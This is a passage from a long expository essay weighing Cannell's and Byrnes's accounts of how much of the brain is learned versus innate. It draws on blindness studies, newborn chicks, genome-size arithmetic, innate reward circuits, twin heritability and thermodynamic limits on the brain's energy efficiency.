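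These results partly support both sides. The link with prefrontal cortex is present soon after birth, so blind adults don't need a new connection to bring language signals into visual cortex. But the pattern seen in sighted people is not there from the start, and experience seems to determine which links become strong. *Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. The infant brain makes too many connections and then removes the less active ones, so links that visual signals would normally crowd out may survive in blind people. Scans at rest are limited evidence for this, because activity in two regions can rise and fall together when both receive signals from a third, and the scans don't show what either region computes.

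Blindness does change how visual cortex connects to prefrontal cortex. In the infants, as in sighted adults, each half of visual cortex had strong links to prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. In blind adults, the links to prefrontal cortex on the same side were much stronger than those to the opposite side.

Makin and Krakauer also point to children born with dense cataracts. After surgery at ages up to 12, these children could see something immediately and even experienced standard visual illusions, which would be surprising if other senses had taken over their visual cortex. But according to *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* (2024), people who gain sight late typically have severe visual impairments, and for babies with cataracts, every week that surgery is delayed lowers the acuity they eventually reach. A usable visual system can therefore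 develop without images, but good vision requires them early in life.

Even in sighted children, not all improvement in vision is due to learning. Maurer and Lewis (2001) report in *Visual acuity* that newborns' acuity is 40 times worse than adults', largely because their retinas are immature. Acuity improves fivefold in the first six months and reaches adult levels by about age six.

In adults, at least one map in the cortex hardly changes when its input disappears. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three people before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards. The lips' part of the body map didn't expand into the missing hand's territory, although earlier studies had suggested that it does. The researchers also trained a program to recognise, from brain activity, which finger a person was moving.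 After the amputation, it could still identify attempted movements of the missing fingers well above chance, with 67% accuracy in one participant after five years. The sample is small, and the study, which Makin co-wrote, can't show whether the map was learned in childhood, but it suggests that adult cortex doesn't simply reassign tissue when its usual input stops.

### Layout, damage and newborn animals

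When a reader asked why cortical areas appear in the same places in everyone, Cannell suggested that much of the answer could be where their inputs arrive. The visual area, for example, would be where it is because signals from the eyes arrive there. This is plausible for primary sensory areas, and the ferret experiments support it. But some of the order within visual areas develops without input from the eyes. Xiao and colleagues describe people born without eyes whose early visual areas are still connected to one another in an orderly map of the visual field.

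Where nerves enter the cortex explains less about the location of higher areas. In most people, a patch in roughly the same place on the underside of the brain responds to faces, although no nerve supplies it with faces specifically. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Michael Arcaro and colleagues report that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face developed no face patches, but did develop patches for other categories and had normal maps of the visual field. They suggest that young monkeys normally look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the same part of the map and the patch forms there. On this account, a consistent location can result from learning on top of an innate map.

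Xiao and colleagues note that touching a face activates the same region in people born blind, so seeing faces can't fully explain why the region responds to them. Its connections to other regions may also contribute. But blind people still have a lifetime of experience with faces, so this finding doesn't show that the region contains an innate description of a face.

Damage to a particular brain area often causes a lasting and specific loss, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell replies that damage to hardware also destroys the software learned on it, so both hypotheses predict this. That reply works for adults, but a stroke around the time of birth is a harder test of the learning hypothesis, because the cortex has learned very little by then and a general learner should be able to use other tissue. Makin and Krakauer report that recovery is often poor and that most of these children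 have lifelong disabilities. Some do develop normal language after damage to the left side, but they use the matching areas on the right, which are already somewhat active during language in other people. This suggests limits on which tissue can do what. However, early strokes also destroy long-distance wiring, and no learning system could do much without the signals that wiring carries.

Foals and wildebeest calves can stand and walk within an hour or two of birth, far too soon to have learned by trial and error. Much of the circuitry that controls walking lies outside the cortex. In the 1960s, Soviet physiologists cut the connection between a cat's brainstem and the higher parts of its brain, and could still make the cat walk on a treadmill by stimulating its brainstem. These findings fit Byrnes's division of the brain well. They conflict only with the view that the whole nervous system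 learns from scratch, which neither Byrnes nor Cannell holds.

Knowledge about the world is harder to assign to the brainstem. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants begin with a few systems of "core knowledge" about objects, agents, number and space. In her account, infants expect objects to continue to exist and follow unbroken paths when out of sight. Infants can't describe what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look, assuming that infants look longer at something surprising or new.

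In an experiment by Philip Kellman and Spelke, *Perception of partly occluded objects in infancy* (1983), four-month-olds watched a rod move back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. When the block was removed, they looked longer at two separate pieces than at a complete rod, as if they had assumed that the rod was whole. But they may have learned this from four months of visual experience. When Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the test with newborns in 1990, the newborns looked longer at the complete rod. Later work with a different kind of motion found signs of the ability in newborns, so failure on one display doesn't prove that it is absent.

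Evidence of a sense of number appears earlier in life. Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers*, played groups of 4 or 12 sounds to babies a few days old, who then looked longer at pictures with the same number of objects. This shows a rough sense of quantity rather than an ability to do arithmetic.

Some claims about what infants know have not held up. Psychologists had reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another to one that hinders it, which looked like an early basis for moral judgement. In 2025, a 37-laboratory project led by Kelsey Lucca found that infants chose the helper about half the time, as they would by chance. The result doesn't affect the evidence on objects or number, but it is a reason to be cautious about findings from small groups of infants.

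### Raising chicks and networks on the same views

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a human baby. Justin Wood's laboratory hatches chicks in darkness and moves them to chambers whose walls are screens. A chick may see only one object during its first week, from a narrow range of angles. Chicks become attached to the first moving thing they see and stay close to it, so the researchers can watch where a chick goes to tell whether it recognises the object from a new angle. Many chicks recognise it, despite having seen no other object.

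*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), from the same laboratory, tests whether this requires innate knowledge of shapes. The researchers built virtual copies of the chambers, recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained networks on those images. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. Those that treated views close together in time as views of the same thing succeeded and failed at much the same angles as the chicks. A general learning method with a simple assumption about time is therefore enough for this task. This doesn't show that chicks use such a method, and they may have had more built in than the networks did.

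Another experiment from the laboratory suggests that some expectations are built in. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood and colleagues raised chicks in a virtual world where objects that went out of sight always reappeared somewhere else. The chicks saw thousands of these events and no normal ones. In tests, they still searched where an object had disappeared, just like chicks raised in a normal world. A system that learned only from what it saw should have learned to expect hidden objects somewhere else. This is the clearest case here of an expectation that existed before experience and persisted despite contrary evidence. But human infants may start with much less built in, since they don't have to fend for themselves from the first day as chicks do.

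### What a match between a network and a brain shows

Cannell also supports his case with similarities between trained networks and the cortex. Researchers usually test for these by showing the same pictures to an animal and a network. They record the response of each neuron, then look for a weighted sum of the network's units that predicts it:

predicted response = b + Σⱼ βⱼ φⱼ(picture)

Here φⱼ is the activity of unit j in the network. The researchers fit the constant b and the weights βⱼ to the neuron's recorded responses to some of the pictures, then predict its responses to the rest. A neuron's responses vary even when an animal sees the same picture twice, so the score is often the share of variation predicted divided by the share that is repeatable. If a network predicts 36% of a neuron's variation and 72% is repeatable, it scores 0.5.

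In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys. The researchers had not trained these networks to imitate neurons, so the result supports the idea that learning a task can produce brain-like features.

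A high score means that a weighted sum of the network's features can reconstruct the neuron's response. The match depends partly on the fitted weights, and the score doesn't depend on how the network got its features. Cannell wrote that a wide variety of learning algorithms reproduce features of the cortex when trained on suitable data, and he called this a computational proof of the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis. This finding is better evidence that the data matter. If many algorithms produce the same features, finding those features in the brain can't identify which algorithm produced them.

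Some of the match between artificial networks and the brain doesn't require training. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, Atlas Kazemian and colleagues (2025) tested networks with random internal weights. Very wide convolutional networks, which detect the same features at every position in an image, predicted much about how monkey and human visual cortex responds to pictures. Widening other designs helped far less. The resemblance in the convolutional networks came from a built-in assumption about images, which is small enough to fit within the weak prior that Cannell allows.

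Matching scores can also hide large differences. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated images that produced nearly the same activity in a network as a natural photograph did. If the network processed images as people do, each generated image should have looked like the photograph to people. But when the activity was matched in the network's later layers, people often couldn't recognise the generated images.

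### How much is learned, and where

Reading and arithmetic are too recent for evolution to have built special circuits for them, and very few people learn to echolocate. The cortex can acquire all three skills, which is good evidence for a powerful general learner, but not evidence that every part of the cortex could have learned all of them.

Primary sensory areas have a rough map before experience, and input during early life shapes the finer circuits. Higher sensory areas appear to start with a bias towards a type of information, such as location, motion or shape, and probably get much of that bias from their connections. The language responses in blind people's visual cortex are the best reason to think these biases are weak. There is much less evidence about prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and reasoning, the abilities that matter most to the comparison with AGI.

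Cannell thinks the rewired ferrets, tongue-based vision and blind echolocators together are decisive evidence against evolved modularity, at least for the cortex. They are strong evidence against the idea that the cortex starts out with finished, specialised programs. They are weaker evidence against the view that each area has an innate aptitude and learns the details. Byrnes can easily accept that view because he allows learning rules to vary across the cortex. Cannell can accept it too, but then his "initial rough architecture" has to include more than a wiring plan with interchangeable parts. None of these experiments measures how much information is innate, so they can't support his figure of 99.999%.

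The chicks' belief in hidden objects is harder for both of them to accommodate. Wood's experiments don't show which part of the brain produces the belief. If it comes from older parts that track moving things, it would be the product of one more innate circuit in Byrnes's steering subsystem. If it comes from the bird's counterpart to the cortex, at least one animal's learning system starts with a belief that a week of contrary evidence doesn't remove.

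## What the genome has to supply: rewards, reflexes and starting biases

The chicks' expectation about hidden objects must have come at least partly from their genes. Cannell's and Byrnes's accounts also require the human genome to supply a good deal, including every innate reward and reflex. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how much information the genome can hold.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record:

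3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 6.2 × 10⁹ bits

That is less than a gigabyte. Suppose the brain has 200 trillion synapses, as Cannell assumed in 2022, and the strength of each takes 5 bits, enough for 32 levels. A full list of strengths would then need

2 × 10¹⁴ × 5 = 10¹⁵ bits

or about 160,000 times what the genome can hold.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, got a similar result by counting the bits needed to specify where synapses lead instead of how strong they are. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so specifying 100 trillion connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Even at the one bit per synapse that *Lost in translation* allows, the total is 10¹⁴ bits, some 16,000 times more than the genome can hold. Small animals don't have this problem. As Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*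 (2024), a table of every possible connection among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* has about 90,000 entries, and the worm's genome can hold some 200 million bits.

The human totals are so large because the calculation treats every synapse as independent of the others. But a rule can be far shorter than the wiring it produces. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. So the calculation rules out a genome that lists the brain's connections one by one, but the genome could still hold many compact rules, and some of them could produce quite specific abilities.

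### Innate behaviour from a small genome

Cannell uses the size of the genome to argue that the brain starts with little and learns the rest. Zador starts from much the same numbers but argues that most animal behaviour is innate, encoded in the genome as compressed rules for wiring the brain. He gives the example of deer mice, whose closely related species dig different burrows, some with much longer and more complex tunnels. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. They can't have copied their foster mothers, but they may have inherited a taste for a certain kind of digging and learned the rest through practice.

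Zador's evolutionary argument is that learning takes time when an animal is most vulnerable. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, and a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will win as long as the adults are equally good. Learning is an advantage when it makes the adults better, usually because the genome can't specify local conditions in advance. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are. Zador accepts that humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, which limits what can be inferred about people from burrowing mice.

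Shuvaev and colleagues, with Zador among them, tested whether compact rules can carry a specific skill. They used two artificial networks. The larger one recognised handwritten digits and had about 600,000 weights. The smaller one stood in for the genome, with only about 2,000 weights. Given the labels of any two neurons in the larger network, it produced a strength for the connection between them. The researchers trained the larger network for a few steps, trained the smaller one to reproduce the resulting weights, reset the larger network to the smaller one's approximation, and repeated the cycle. They were looking for a "genome" G with a low value of

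J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

Here E₀ is the larger network's error before it has any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets the strength of the penalty on that size.

The larger network, built from its "genome", then recognised 94% of digits before any training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. A genome about a thousand times smaller than the network still gave 79%. For colour photographs of things like cars and cats, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% before training, compared with 89% after full training.

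These results are good evidence that a small genome can specify a skill without listing every connection, but much weaker evidence that this happens at the scale of a human brain, where the compression would have to be hundreds of times greater. The method also copies trained weights back into the genome, whereas animals can't write what they learn into their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues say they didn't intend the method as a detailed model of evolution.

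The inherited skills also helped less with new learning than the researchers had hoped. The networks started at a higher level but improved no faster. A network with innate digit recognition learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than a random one, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. In a harder test, researchers passed on parts of a network trained on photographs to a new network, then trained the new one to read house numbers. Inheriting the first two layers helped, but inheriting the last two made learning slower than starting from scratch. Early layers tend to detect general features such as edges, so the result fits the idea that genes give the brain broad starting biases and the details are learned from experience.

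A newer experiment used the same idea to connect copies of a module, much as the cortex seems to repeat one basic circuit. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes memory networks built from identical modules of 20 to 80 neurons. Training the links directly takes M² weights for each pair of adjoining modules of M neurons, or about 243,000 for a chain of 39 modules with 80 neurons each. A small generating network produced working links with orders of magnitude fewer trainable weights, and that number hardly grew as the chain got longer. With smaller modules the reduction was modest, but the generated links withstood random damage better.

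### What the steering subsystem senses and sends

In Byrnes's theory, most innate content is in the steering subsystem, the hypothalamus and brainstem. He compares this subsystem to the part of a company's software that handles particular requirements, such as which form to attach to a tax return in California. The subsystem's rules might include contracting certain muscles to vomit, or raising goosebumps when the body is cold.

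The subsystem has its own senses to supply the information such rules need. The superior colliculus handles vision, a cluster of cells in the lower brainstem handles taste, and smell seems to reach the subsystem by a separate route. The cortex also processes these senses. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that any sensible designer would include both, although the neuroscientist David Linden has used the duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design. A mouse, for example, runs when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape is often a bird. For this to work from birth, fixed wiring has to connect a detector for the shape to the circuits for running. The visual cortex can't supply that detector because the neurons involved depend on learning, which is also why genes can't connect a hunger circuit to the idea of a bakery. But a learning system can easily pick up the smell of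 one particular tree, which no gene could describe.

The subsystem acts directly when a response must work the first time, as with the mouse. It also sends the learning subsystem rewards, and signals that train particular predictors by indicating what just happened, for example that the body has produced goosebumps or started to flee. It can direct attention too, and Byrnes cites evidence that the brainstem draws newborns towards faces and speech. He thinks the subsystem also adjusts how different regions learn.

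Hunger shows how these signals could produce an adult desire. When the body runs short of food, cells in the hypothalamus create the feeling of hunger and make food more rewarding. They also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. None of this involves any knowledge of restaurants. Suppose a child eats noodle soup for the first time. Innate taste circuits register something nourishing, and the steering subsystem sends a signal s = 1. A predictor in the striatum receives input from many neurons in the cortex, with activities xᵢ, and tries to anticipate that signal. A textbook rule shows how it could learn, though the brain's own rule may be more complicated:

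prediction ŝ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

change in wᵢ = η(s − ŝ)xᵢ

If one neuron responds to the smell of the soup, and η is 0.5, the predictions on successive visits are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. A neuron that is also active when no food follows, perhaps one that responds to traffic noise, sometimes gains weight and sometimes loses it. The predictor comes to rely mostly on neurons that are informative about food.

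The cortex meanwhile learns which shop sells the soup and what the shop is called. Years later, a friend's message mentioning the name activates the neurons for the soup, and the predictor responds as though food were near. The steering subsystem combines this prediction with the state of the body. In the simplest version, it would multiply the prediction by a hunger level between 0 and 1, so the same message is tempting before lunch but has little effect afterwards. The adult now wants to go to a particular shop, although only taste, hunger and a general way of learning to predict them were innate.

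### Rewarding a concept that has to be learned

Genes can fairly easily attach a reward to food because food has a taste. Many people also want to be admired, but no sense organ detects admiration. To recognise it, a person needs concepts of other minds, reputation and often a particular profession, none of which exist at birth. It is hard to see how genes could attach a reward to something the brain hasn't yet learned to represent.

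In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that genes mostly can't specify circuits that detect learned concepts. He compared the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn what a tree is, but before training begins the programmer can't write code that finds the concept inside the network, because nobody knows where it will be or what form it will take. Turner inferred that genes likewise can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, or thinks another person has higher status. They can specify a detector for a cute face, because signals from the eye arrive at predictable places.

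Turner described three possibilities. Evolution may have found a method for locating learned concepts, and AI developers could use it too. It may have found a method that they can't copy. Or genes may be unable to directly address most of the concepts people care about. He favoured the third, and later put the chance that genes access several interesting mental events at about 3%.

One of his arguments is that a person born blind organises the cortex so differently that a circuit checking the usual place for the concept of "person" would miss it. But touching a face activates roughly the same region in blind people as seeing one does in sighted people, which weakens the argument. Byrnes makes a safer argument. He grants that most people might store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps within a millimetre, but doubts that they use the same individual neurons.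 Genes would need to pick out those neurons to wire them to a fear circuit.

Byrnes's solution is that the predictors locate the concept by trial and error, as in the noodle example, so genes don't have to. For admiration, the innate signal might come from a smiling face turned towards the child and a warm tone of voice. Predictors would learn to anticipate this signal from praise, later from applause or a good review, and eventually from the thought of impressing a colleague. This is a sketch, and Byrnes treats social instincts as harder to explain than food.

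Two examples make this kind of mechanism more plausible. In Asterisk, the neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a crude innate cue, one object setting another in motion. The model labels the likely cause a "hand", and can then learn to judge where people are looking, since eyes tend to turn towards hands. The second example is the young songbird, which memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note came out closer to the memorised version or further from it. The genome can't contain that particular song, so the bird's brain must compute reward from something it has learned. But songbirds have specialised circuits for song, and it is probably much easier for genes to build a reward around a memory with a reserved place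 in the brain than around an idea like reputation.

Cannell thinks evolution solved Turner's problem repeatedly, using a method he calls proxy matching. An innate circuit picks out roughly the right thing during a critical period, and a learned circuit that matches the innate one gradually takes over. For example, a newly hatched chick follows large moving things that stay nearby, which are nearly always its parents, and later recognises the parents themselves. This also explains why a chick can become attached to a human or a glider. Cannell extends the idea to sexual attraction and jealousy, where the evidence is much weaker. Turner replied that imprinting begins with something the chick can see, so it isn't an example of an inaccessible concept.

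Another reader of *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* objected that animals had circuits for managing hunger and danger long before they had a cortex. The cortex learned to predict the bodily signals from these older circuits, which ties its concepts to those signals. For example, thinking about a stranger with a weapon is enough to set off a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asked for evidence that these circuits give genes meaningful access to abstract concepts.

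Much of this disagreement is about what "access" means. Nobody in it defends a gene for detecting thoughts about status. Turner has a strong argument if access requires a direct connection to the right neurons. But if it only requires that most people with an ordinary upbringing come to want roughly what their genes favour, predictors and proxies could provide it, with occasional mistakes like the one involving the chick and the glider.

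### The objection from heritability

With Quintin Pope, Turner built shard theory partly on this argument. It holds that crude innate rewards and experience together produce human values. Geoffrey Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, called it a relatively "blank slate" theory and said that genetic studies contradict it. Miller is an evolutionary psychologist, and his evidence concerns heritability, the share of the differences among people that comes from genetic differences:

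heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. A simple estimate is therefore twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins correlate at 0.60 on some measure of values and fraternal twins at 0.35, the estimate is 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.50.

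Miller cites a 2015 analysis that combined studies of over 14 million twin pairs and found an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 traits. Growing up in the same family usually made a negligible difference. Miller says the pattern extends to political, religious and moral values. He also argues that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates, yet the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Some heritable traits, such as voting and parenting behaviour, can't appear until later in life.

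We can learn little from these figures about how genes influence values. A trait can be innate but barely heritable. Genes give nearly everyone two legs, for example, and many of the exceptions are due to accidents. Voting behaviour is heritable, but presumably no brain circuit evolved specifically for it. Miller acknowledges that behaviour genetics explains differences among people, not how a trait develops. Twin studies also usually compare people within one society, so they can't measure the effect of the culture those people share.

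Byrnes accepts the twin studies and thinks they fit his theory. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values* on LessWrong, he imagines Alice, whose innate rewards make her receptive to authoritarian ideas. A sheltered childhood might keep her from hearing any. By adulthood she has probably encountered them and found them appealing, so her genes explain more of her politics at 40 than at 10. He adds that the reward function changes as the body develops, for example at puberty.

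Cannell suggested that people differ in the settings of their learning systems, such as the strength of curiosity or how long the brain takes to mature. Small differences could have large effects after 20 years of learning. Pope said he would have guessed anyway that genes explain about half the variation in values. He added that shard theory is about mechanism and rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

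Miller also pointed out that genes build a spine or a heart without first "scanning" a finished one, and asked why values should be different. Pope answered that the difficulty is connecting a fixed circuit to a concept whose location depends on learning. Genes guide the growth of both the heart and the nerves that reach it, so those connections don't pose the same problem.

A stronger part of Miller's case is that genetic differences affect the structure of the whole cortex, not just the older regions beneath it. Shard theory assumes that the cortex starts out random at a local level. Byrnes keeps that assumption but agrees that the large-scale wiring is mostly or entirely innate, and thinks it biases each area towards certain kinds of pattern. This is a substantial concession if "learned from scratch" means that genes leave the cortex shapeless.

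Miller also cited Cosmides and Tooby, who have argued since the 1980s that a genome doesn't need to store facts about gravity or solid objects if every child is certain to encounter them. Evolution can build a brain that relies on getting this information from experience. An ability could then be learned in Byrnes's sense and still be an adaptation with a specific purpose, and the limited space in the genome would not be an argument against such adaptations.

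### How many innate objectives?

Byrnes estimates that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. A 5,000-line description of the circuitry, with 50 characters per line and 8 bits per character, would take 2 million bits, about 1/3,000 of the genome's capacity. So we can't use the genome's capacity to determine whether people have five innate drives or 500.

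Cannell expects a small set of simple drives, with a general motive such as empowerment or curiosity guiding most learning. But to explain particular motives he adds innate detectors for faces, heights, loud sounds, body symmetry and several emotional expressions, so his list isn't very short. His claim is better read as one about how much influence the simple drives have than about how many there are. Drives such as hunger and thirst quickly subside once satisfied, and he thinks they are far too weak to train a whole brain.

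In 2016 Marblestone proposed that evolution gave the brain many highly specific cost functions, each of which scores how well some part of the cortex is doing and changes what it learns. Byrnes's list covers hunger, pain, disgust, fear of spiders, a sense of beauty and many social drives. His account also includes many predictors, but these aren't extra goals. One might predict only that the person is about to cry. The items on his list need not all matter equally. Byrnes has said that two or three circuits might account for the main features of human social instincts, with hundreds more adding details.

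Some anatomical evidence suggests that the steering subsystem is complicated. Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types. A general learner could manage with fewer types repeated many times, whereas a collection of specific drives would probably need more. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, so we can't infer the number of rewards from the number of cell types. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. It would help to know how many separate teaching signals reach the mammalian striatum, and whether each one follows a different innate reaction.

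Experiments that switch off particular circuits could test the disagreement more directly. If animals have an innate reward for status, disabling its source should make them care less about rank without reducing their general interest in controlling their surroundings. If they learn to want status because it brings control, as Cannell thinks people do, researchers should find no circuit with that effect. Silencing an innate detector after an animal has formed a learned preference could also help to separate proxy matching from Byrnes's predictors. The preference should last if the learned circuit has taken over, as in Cannell's account, but drift or fade if Byrnes is right, because the predictor would have lost the signal that keeps it accurate.

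Genetic studies might help by looking at which motives vary together. Motives should vary together more if people differ in a few general settings than if they differ in many separate drives. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a single gene often affects many traits. Marblestone expects that properly testing Byrnes's theory would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

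## How close the brain is to the physical limits of computing

Cannell's claim that the brain is near the practical limits of efficiency needs its own evidence, because it doesn't depend on how much of the mind is innate. He compares the energy the brain uses for one operation with the least energy the operation could take. Most of the argument since 2022 has been about how to calculate that minimum.

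### The heat cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 without checking which it held. Before the reset, the cell could have been in either of two states, but afterwards it can only be in one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the number of possible states of the machine and its surroundings shrink overall, so the surroundings have to make up for what the cell lost. They do this by absorbing heat, and the least amount is

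E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature this Landauer limit is about 0.018 electronvolts, or 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through one volt.) Johnston (2012), in *Wiping data will cost you energy*, reported the first measurement of this heat, more than 50 years after Landauer predicted it. The experimenters used a laser to create two neighbouring traps for a tiny bead, and tracked the bead as it flipped between them.

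The limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle avoid most of this energy use. Reaching the limit also requires erasing very slowly, so a fast machine has to use more energy. Erasing bits at a lower temperature takes less energy, but the energy used by the refrigerator cancels the saving.

### Cannell's estimate

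In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell starts with the cost of a reliable switch. A device that stores a bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or random heat will flip it. The chance of such an error is roughly

α = e^(−E/kT)

where E is the height of the barrier. At room temperature, a barrier of 0.018 electronvolts fails about half the time, one of 0.1 electronvolts about 2% of the time, and one of 1 electronvolt about once in 10¹⁷ tries. Computer chips switch so often that they need odds like the last of these. Cannell therefore uses about 1 electronvolt as the cost of a reliable switch and 0.1 as the cost of an unreliable one. He assumes that the machine loses this energy as heat each time.

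He then treats a wire as a row of tiny devices, each about a nanometre long, that copy the bit from one end to the other. If each copy costs about 1 electronvolt, sending a bit takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. The brain's wiring would stretch for about 10⁹ metres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, and Cannell assumes that it carries 10 bits per second on average:

10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt

With less reliable signals, the figure could be nearer 0.1 watts. He says estimates of the power the brain's wiring actually uses are within about a factor of ten of his range.

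The remaining cost is for computing at the synapses. Cannell treats what a synapse does as roughly one multiplication, in which an incoming signal is scaled by the strength of the connection. Digital chips multiply strings of 0s and 1s, but a synapse is analog: its output depends on how many charged particles flow. That number varies at random by about its own square root, so N particles can distinguish only about √N levels. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, which requires

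N ≈ 256² ≈ 65,000

This is close to Cannell's figure of 100,000 charge carriers. At 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, an 8-bit multiplication takes at least 10,000 electronvolts. He estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ such multiplications a second, based on 200 trillion synapses that are each active about once every two seconds. Together, these multiplications would need between about 0.1 and 1 watt.

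Including the wiring raises the minimum power to as much as about 2 watts. Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts, and concludes that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a machine of its size.

### The same energy against different minimums

The brain's actual cost per operation is easy to work out from these figures. At the lower rate of 10¹⁴ operations a second, it is

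10 ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10⁻¹³ joules ≈ 600,000 electronvolts

Whether this looks wasteful depends almost entirely on the minimum it is compared with:

| Minimum | Electronvolts | Brain's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, at the Landauer limit | 0.018 | about 30 million |
| 8-bit digital multiplication, in principle | 0.32 | about 2 million |
| One reliable switch in a conventional machine | 1 | about 600,000 |
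| 8-bit analog multiplication, on Cannell's estimate | 10,000 | about 60 |

At 10¹⁵ operations a second, each multiple would be ten times smaller.

Comparing the brain's energy use with the Landauer limit for one bit isn't quite fair, because even a rough multiplication normally discards more than one bit. But Cannell's minimum could easily be too high. It assumes that the device has to be analog, needs 8 bits of precision, and can never recover the energy in its signals. His critics have challenged all three assumptions.

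### Whether a machine has to lose the energy

DaemonicSigil's reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, points out that storing a bit behind a high barrier doesn't oblige a machine to lose the whole height of the barrier when it erases the bit. In principle it can recover most of that energy, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat. DaemonicSigil also sees no reason why a multiplication has to be analog. A digital one could take two 8-bit numbers and discard both, which erases 16 bits at about 0.02 electronvolts each:

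2 × 8 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts

Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and slowing it down could recover the energy used to launch it.

Cannell replied that he was describing conventional machines, including brains and every computer now on sale, which lose the full energy of a bit when they erase it. He also thought the 0.32-electronvolt figure didn't account for how engineers would have to build the multiplier. He estimated that a digital circuit that did everything a synapse does, including storing and updating its own strength, would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. Each transistor would use 1 electronvolt, or 10 including wiring, so the circuit would use at least 100,000 to a million electronvolts per operation. By this estimate, the brain's 600,000 electronvolts is about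 as good as a conventional digital design could manage.

DaemonicSigil tested the point about recovery with a simulation, described in *time and energy costs to erase a bit*. It models a particle that can sit on either side of a barrier, with one side meaning 0 and the other 1. One of Landauer's own methods leaves the barrier in place and raises the energy of the 1 side until the particle spills over. With an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, this costs about 20 kT, or half an electronvolt. DaemonicSigil's method uses the fact that the machine doesn't need to protect a bit it is about to erase:

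1. The machine first moves the particle gently into the space where the barrier was, so that it can wander between the two halves.
2. It then slowly raises the energy of one half, which leaves the particle in the other.

This uses only 0.81 kT of energy for the same reliability, close to the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT. But it takes about 1,200 times as long as the particle typically needs to jump between neighbouring states. DaemonicSigil suggests a machine could compensate by running many slow erasers in parallel.

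Cannell objected that lowering a barrier reliably is itself a switching operation, which also uses energy. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves the same way every time, whatever the bit's value, so moving it creates no new information to erase. This seems right in principle, and Landauer's own method also requires something to raise and lower energies on schedule.

Mike Frank, a reversible computing researcher whom both sides had cited, joined the discussion. He said his estimate of about 1 electronvolt was for conventional designs that throw away the signal's energy. More complicated methods can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, though they generally take longer. He added that most analyses of them leave out the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial.

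Cannell's figure of 1 electronvolt is also reasonable for ordinary chips for a reason that he didn't give. The clock signals that drive them look the same forwards and backwards in time. For machines controlled in this way, the minimum work for an erasure with a small error rate ε is about

½ kT ln(1/ε)

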